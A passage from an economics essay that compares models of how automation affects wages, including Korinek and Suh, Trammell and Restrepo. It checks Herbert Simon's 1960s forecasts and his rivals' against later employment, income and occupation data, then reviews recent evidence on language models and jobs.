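Whether wages rise depends on how fast saving adds capital as automation advances. If capital always grew fast enough to keep its return constant, as in Simon's argument, every advance would raise wages until machines could do the last task, and wages would then collapse at once. If saving is slower, wages fall sooner. In one example with ten units of capital for every unit of labor, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent.

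Korinek and Suh also simulate four futures:

- If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages and output both keep rising, with output growing at about 2 percent.
- If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the process is complete. The starting values imply a wage of about 1.40, which falls to 0.50, while output ends up growing by 18 percent a year.
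- If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

People could also reserve some jobs for themselves, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

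The economist Philip Trammell doubts that theory can predict where wages would settle. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), he criticizes how Korinek and Suh model the move from today's economy to one in which machines fully replace people. They change how easily capital can substitute for labor while holding a second parameter fixed, but holding a different one fixed could produce any wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. The criticism doesn't undermine the mechanism of the wage collapse, but it means that the size of the collapse depends on an arbitrary choice.

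Trammell starts by comparing robots to a larger population. If the number of people and the stock of equipment both double, wages needn't change. Whether robots raise or lower wages then depends on details. Wages may fall if natural resources run short, or if investors move capital out of tools for workers and into robots, as they do in the full-automation example.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, considers wages below subsistence a plausible outcome. His argument requires that AI workers be perfect substitutes for people and that output grow more slowly than the number of workers and the amount of capital, for instance because land is fixed. In comments on Trammell's post, Barnett called these conditions "fairly plausible", while Trammell declined to take a side.

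In a version of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, suppose natural resources earn 10 percent of income and technology does not change. Multiplying the combined number of workers and machines by a thousand then cuts wages in half. This decline is slow relative to the expansion, and better technology could offset it. Wages would fall faster if resources took a growing share of income.

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer who disagrees with Barnett, denies that AI will be a perfect substitute for people. To be one, it would have to surpass them by the same factor at everything, and an AI worth a thousand programmers may be worth only two economists. People could then specialize, and they would have better tools than ever. They would also own the AI and could spend the proceeds on things that other people make. Tabarrok thinks none of this was true of horses. His critics answer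 that horses weren't perfect substitutes for engines either, since a horse can steer itself and find its own feed. Tabarrok also grants that the goods people make could become so cheap that their earnings fall even as they produce more. Imperfect substitution ensures that people have a comparative advantage in something, but Simon conceded that this may not earn them a living wage.

### Scarce computing power

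Scarce computing power could also protect human jobs. As in Simon's office example, people could keep some of the work even if an AI could do all of it, as long as there wasn't enough computing power to do everything at once.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses this idea to predict that as computing power expands, wages will converge to the *opportunity cost* of the computing that could replace a worker, which is the value of what that computing could produce elsewhere. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing that could earn $30 elsewhere, an employer will pay that person up to $30. Scarcity therefore protects wages as well as jobs, but only to the extent that computing stays valuable. Labor's share of national income still goes to zero, because computing power grows while the number of workers doesn't. Some work may still be done only by people, but none of it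 is essential to growth.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion by assuming that seeing, moving and handling objects take far more computing than reasoning does. Simon similarly ranked the eyes, hands and legs as harder to automate than the brain. Under this assumption, people could keep essential physical jobs, and a positive share of income, for a long time. They would keep them forever only if computing power stopped growing or machines could never do the work.

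*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides work differently, by how easily its results can be measured. Pay for easily measured work falls toward the cost of computing, while pay for other work rises with the productivity of the whole economy. This advantage is easily lost, because a new way of measuring a job's results moves the job into the first group.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job survives until machines can do all of its core tasks. If jobs consisted of ten tasks drawn at random and machines could do 99 percent of tasks, about one job in ten would still need a person. Total labor income collapses near full automation mainly because few jobs are left, though those jobs may still pay well. The paper contrasts this with an earlier model by Ray and Mookherjee, in which labor's share of income also shrinks to zero but wages rise without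 limit.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds the opposite pattern in one simulated market, where all fourteen human workers keep their jobs when AI firms enter, but their wages fall because their combinations of skills are no longer scarce. They can keep competing with AI that is better at their specialties as long as the lower wage exceeds what they could get by leaving.

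## Jobs, incomes and occupations since 1965

In a March 1966 review of *The Shape of Automation*, Robert Heilbroner predicted that the economy would run out of either jobs or things people wanted to buy. He took Simon's forecast of average family income and kept doubling it every twenty years, reaching $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 after a century. He thought demand would hit a ceiling long before then, "unless the economy is to become a collective vomitorium" (quoted in Akst, *Automation Anxiety*, 2013).

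In his letter to The New York Review of Books dismissing the fear of joblessness, Simon also defended his income forecasts. He asked whether he or Heilbroner would have trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average he expected for 1986, or the $28,000 he expected for 2006. He was sure people could think of reasonable uses for $112,000, "given a little advance warning".

In the same issue of The New York Review of Books, Heilbroner answered that workers leaving farms and factories had found jobs in services partly because machines had been slow to arrive there. He expected machines to displace service workers just as effectively. The remedies would then be public jobs, shorter hours and earlier retirement. He expected consumption to reach its ceiling in 50 to 75 years, between 2016 and 2041.

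Simon had a parallel dispute with the economist Ben Seligman. In *The Automation Bogy*, an article in Dissent, he complained that Seligman, Heilbroner and others offered a choice between overeating and boredom, and added that jobless people would not be able to buy the food. Seligman had made a more specific case in *Automation and the State*, written in 1964 for Commentary. He calculated that, at the rate productivity was then growing, the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to replace those that technology removed, and another 1.5 million for young people entering the workforce. He compared the 1964 tax cut to "trying to light a match to Antarctica" and expected it to do almost nothing for hardcore unemployment.

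### Employment

Seligman's prediction failed quickly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment rose from 67.8 million in 1963 to 77.9 million in 1969, and unemployment fell from 5.7 to 3.5 percent. Even after subtracting the jobs that machines eliminated, the economy added 1.7 million jobs a year, more than the 1.5 million that Seligman said young people needed. The tax cut was not the only cause of the boom, since spending on the Vietnam War also contributed. But the unemployment of the early 1960s clearly responded to demand, as Simon and the Automation Commission had argued.

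| Year | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.5% | 56.2% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 58.0% |
| 1982 | 9.7% | 57.8% |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 64.4% |
| 2010 | 9.6% | 58.5% |
| 2025 | 4.3% | 59.7% |

The unemployment rate that Simon cited in his letter, "below 4 per cent and dropping," didn't last. From 1970 to 2017 the annual rate was never below 4 percent, and from 1965 to 2025 it averaged 5.9 percent. But unemployment rose in recessions and fell afterward, with no upward trend over sixty years of computerization. Simon correctly forecast that automation would not cause lasting mass unemployment.

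The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and workers permanently displaced by machines would likely be among them. The share of adults with jobs takes them into account. It rose until 2000, mainly because more women took paid work, and had fallen to 59.2 percent by September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment-Population Ratio*. Much of the recent fall comes from an aging population. Among people aged 25 to 54, the share with jobs in 2025 was within about a percentage point of its 2000 level.

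These totals don't show the large loss of work among men. Akst reports that the proportion of men outside the labor force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent. Some had retired early by choice, but many had lost factory jobs and never worked again. Akst blames both trade and technology. These men may have experienced technological unemployment, but it can't be separated from the effects of imports in the national figures.

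### The income forecast

Simon's figures of $14,000 and $28,000 have to be adjusted for inflation before they can be checked. Average family income reached $34,920 in 1986 and $77,320 in 2006, but most of that increase was inflation, so a direct comparison would make him look far too cautious. Akst says that the $28,000 was family income in 1966 dollars. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Mean Family Income in the United States* puts the 1966 average at $8,395 in the money of the time, and its *Real Mean Family Income in the United States* puts it at $68,190 in 2025 dollars. One 1966 dollar is therefore worth about $8.12 in 2025 dollars.

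| Year | Simon's forecast, 1966 dollars | Simon's forecast, 2025 dollars | Actual mean, 2025 dollars | Annual growth since 1966, forecast | Annual growth since 1966, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $14,000 | $113,700 | $91,780 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 2006 | $28,000 | $227,400 | $118,100 | 3.1% | 1.4% |

Average family income was about four-fifths of what Simon expected for 1986 and about half of what he expected for 2006. It did not pass his 1986 figure until 2000. In 2025 it was $152,400, and if it keeps growing at its average rate since 1966, it will reach his 2006 figure around 2054.

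His growth rate was reasonable when he chose it. Average family income grew by 3.0 percent a year from 1953 to 1966, 2.8 percent from 1966 to 1973, and only 0.8 percent from 1973 to 1986. Productivity growth slowed at about the same time, to roughly 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995, compared with the 3 percent that Seligman gave for 1947 to 1960. Simon's income forecasts were too high largely because technology raised output more slowly than he expected, whereas the alarmists had worried that it would raise output too fast.

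Median family income grew more slowly than average family income. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Real Median Family Income in the United States*, the median rose from $61,180 in 1966 to $89,210 in 2006, a gain of less than 1 percent a year. As a share of average family income, it fell from 90 percent to 76 percent over the same period.

Family income is also an imperfect test of a forecast about wages. It includes rent and dividends, and it rises when a second member of the family takes a job, so it can grow while hourly pay stays the same. But families also became smaller, so income per person grew faster than family income.

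### Pay, productivity and labor's share

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, compares hourly pay with productivity in *The Productivity–Pay Gap*. After inflation, output per hour rose 61.8 percent from 1979 to 2020, while typical workers' hourly pay, including benefits, rose 17.5 percent. Real wages rose, as Simon forecast, but most workers received much less than a proportional share of the gains.

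In *Productivity and Pay* (2018), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers compared periods of faster and slower productivity growth between 1973 and 2016 to see whether productivity still affected pay. When productivity growth was one percentage point higher, median pay grew 0.7 to 1 point faster. So productivity still seems to raise wages, while something else holds them down. If that were mainly automation, the gap between productivity and pay should have widened most when productivity grew fastest, but they found little sign of this.

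Labor's share of income used to be roughly constant, but Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, wrote in 2016 that it had been falling for about two decades. The McKinsey Global Institute (2019), in *A new look at the declining labor share of income in the United States*, estimated that in private business outside farming it fell from 63.3 percent in 2000 to 56.7 percent in 2016. It attributed only about 12 percent of the decline to automation and other substitution of capital for labor, and more to booms in commodities and real estate, faster depreciation and the growth of dominant companies. Such estimates depend heavily on the method, and the causes overlap, since a company may become dominant by automating.

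A fall in labor's share of income is consistent with Simon's wage equation. In the earlier example, when firms adopt a method that needs far less labor, the wage rises from 1.12 to 1.70, but labor's share of output falls from 56 to 34 percent. Simon forecast the level of wages and said much less about how income would be divided between workers and owners.

Particular groups can lose income even when the average rises. Akst cites calculations by Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009. For men without a high school diploma, they fell by 66 percent. Part of the decline comes from men who stopped working altogether.

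### Which occupations grew

In the 1960 essay on the corporation, Simon expected that by 1985 a smaller share of people would do routine production and clerical work, and a larger share would work in maintenance, design, personal service and sales. He was right about production. Manufacturing employed about 27 percent of nonfarm workers in 1965 and about 8 percent in 2025, though the decline was due to imports as well as machines.

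Simon's forecast about clerical work had not come true by the date he set. Clerical workers were about 15 percent of employed Americans in 1960 and over 18 percent in 1980. Companies used computers to process many more records, and for two decades that took more clerks. The share then fell to about 14 percent by 2000 and about 10 percent by the mid-2020s.

The record is also mixed for the occupations that were forecast to grow. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, management and professional jobs, which include most design work, accounted for 73.1 million of the 170.8 million people in the labor force, or 43 percent. That is about twice the share in 1960. Service occupations grew too. But between 1983 and the 2020s, mechanics and repairers fell from about 4 percent of workers to about 3 percent, and sales workers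 from about 12 percent to about 9 percent. Technical progress also produces machines that need less repair and shops that need fewer assistants. Small differences mean little, because the government has redefined many occupations since 1960.

Bookkeepers followed the same path as other clerks. There were about 1.6 million in 1972 and just under 2 million in 1983, or about 19 per thousand workers in both years, so the decline that Simon's office example illustrated began only after 1983. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series counts 1.11 million full-time bookkeeping clerks in 2000, about 8 per thousand workers. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* puts the whole occupation, including part-timers, at 1.17 million in 2024, about 7 per thousand, and projects a further fall of 5.84 percent over ten years.

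Stenographers, whose numbers were supposed to rise in that example, almost disappeared. Executives began to use recording machines and later typed their own letters, and shorthand survived mainly in courtrooms and captioning. Simon's speeds were hypothetical, so this doesn't refute the principle of comparative advantage, but it does show a weakness in using the principle to forecast jobs. He considered whether a person or a computer would take the dictation, but dictation itself became rare.

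Langlois judged Simon's forecasts more generously, writing in 2002 that the predictions in the 1960 essay "hold up remarkably well". He cited cases in which machines left people with more demanding work. Automatic telephone switches replaced operators but needed skilled technicians and later programmers. A backhoe driver needs more skill than a laborer with a shovel. People also act as buffers between a disorderly world and a system that needs standard inputs, as when a professor turns an essay into a letter grade for the registrar. These cases support Simon's account of the *kind* of work that people keep, but they don't show how many people do it. Langlois's verdict is too favorable if it extends to Simon's forecast of the number of clerks in 1985.

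Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, describes a division of work close to Simon's, in which computers replace workers in routine tasks that a programmer can write down and make problem solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. But the routine tasks were mostly in jobs with middling pay. Autor found that wage gains over several decades had gone disproportionately to people at the top and bottom of the distribution, a pattern economists call *polarization*. Akst summarizes the job market Autor describes as an hourglass, with growth in fields such as finance and food service and fewer jobs in between. Autor did not expect polarization to continue very far into the future.

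Simon expected machines to take over routine work and leave people both executive problem solving and face-to-face services. Those jobs pay very differently, but he didn't conclude that workers in the middle of the pay range might have to take lower-paid jobs.

### How his rivals did

Consumption has not reached the ceiling Heilbroner described, although the period he gave runs until 2041. Families have more than twice the real income they had in 1966 and spend most of it. He was right that machines would enter the service sector, but there were still service jobs for workers to move into. Public employment, one of his remedies, fell from about 17 percent of nonfarm jobs in 1965 to about 15 percent in 2025. Shorter hours match events better. The average week for nonsupervisory workers in private business fell from nearly 39 hours to about 34, partly because more people work part-time.

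In the early 1980s, Wassily Leontief projected that unemployment in Austria would reach 10 percent by 1990. The actual rate was a little over 5 percent on the national measure and lower on the international one. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and Faye Duchin projected that clerical workers would fall from about 18 percent of the American workforce in 1978 to about 11 percent in 2000 if automation spread quickly. The actual share in 2000 was about 14 percent. Leontief was right that the share would fall but was about twenty years early, much as Simon was about clerical work.

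Leontief did better with an argument that used no numbers. Reviewing the Automation Commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he wrote that the issue was how national income would be divided between hired workers and the owners of capital and land, not the level of demand. He recalled that the economist David Ricardo had once believed that workers would share in the benefits of machinery, but had later concluded that it was often "very injurious" to them. The fall in labor's share of income after 2000 supports Leontief's view that the question was important, whatever part automation played in the decline.

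### Jobs since language models spread

In November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, unemployment was 4.0 percent, lower than in 1965. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) also reports that hiring had stalled. The low unemployment rate rules out mass joblessness so far, but it can't show whether particular people have lost jobs to AI or whether hiring would have been stronger without it.

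Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count relies on company announcements, so it may include layoffs that executives blamed on AI but that had other causes, and it would miss any jobs that companies quietly left unfilled because of AI. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend. Those additional jobs come from building AI and might not last once the building slows.

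The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people whom employers never hired, so a count of layoffs would miss it. The report names AI as a possible cause, but a comparison with a trend can't identify the cause, because higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 would leave a similar gap. Even if AI caused all of it, 1.5 million jobs is less than 1 percent of the labor force.

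In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow workers of different ages from late 2022 to mid-2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

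The comparison is between workers at the same firm, so it removes the effect of anything that affects them all equally, such as a fall in sales. It can't remove the effect of a shock that falls mainly on beginners in exposed occupations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and rising interest rates hit them at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The result held when the three economists excluded technology firms, which weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it.

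In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed after the arrival of personal computers and the internet. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in those earlier periods, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a broad upheaval by 2025, but weak evidence against the payroll study, because people aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are too small a group to move the national mix by much.

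Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. The records end in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and could not yet do a day's work in software on their own.
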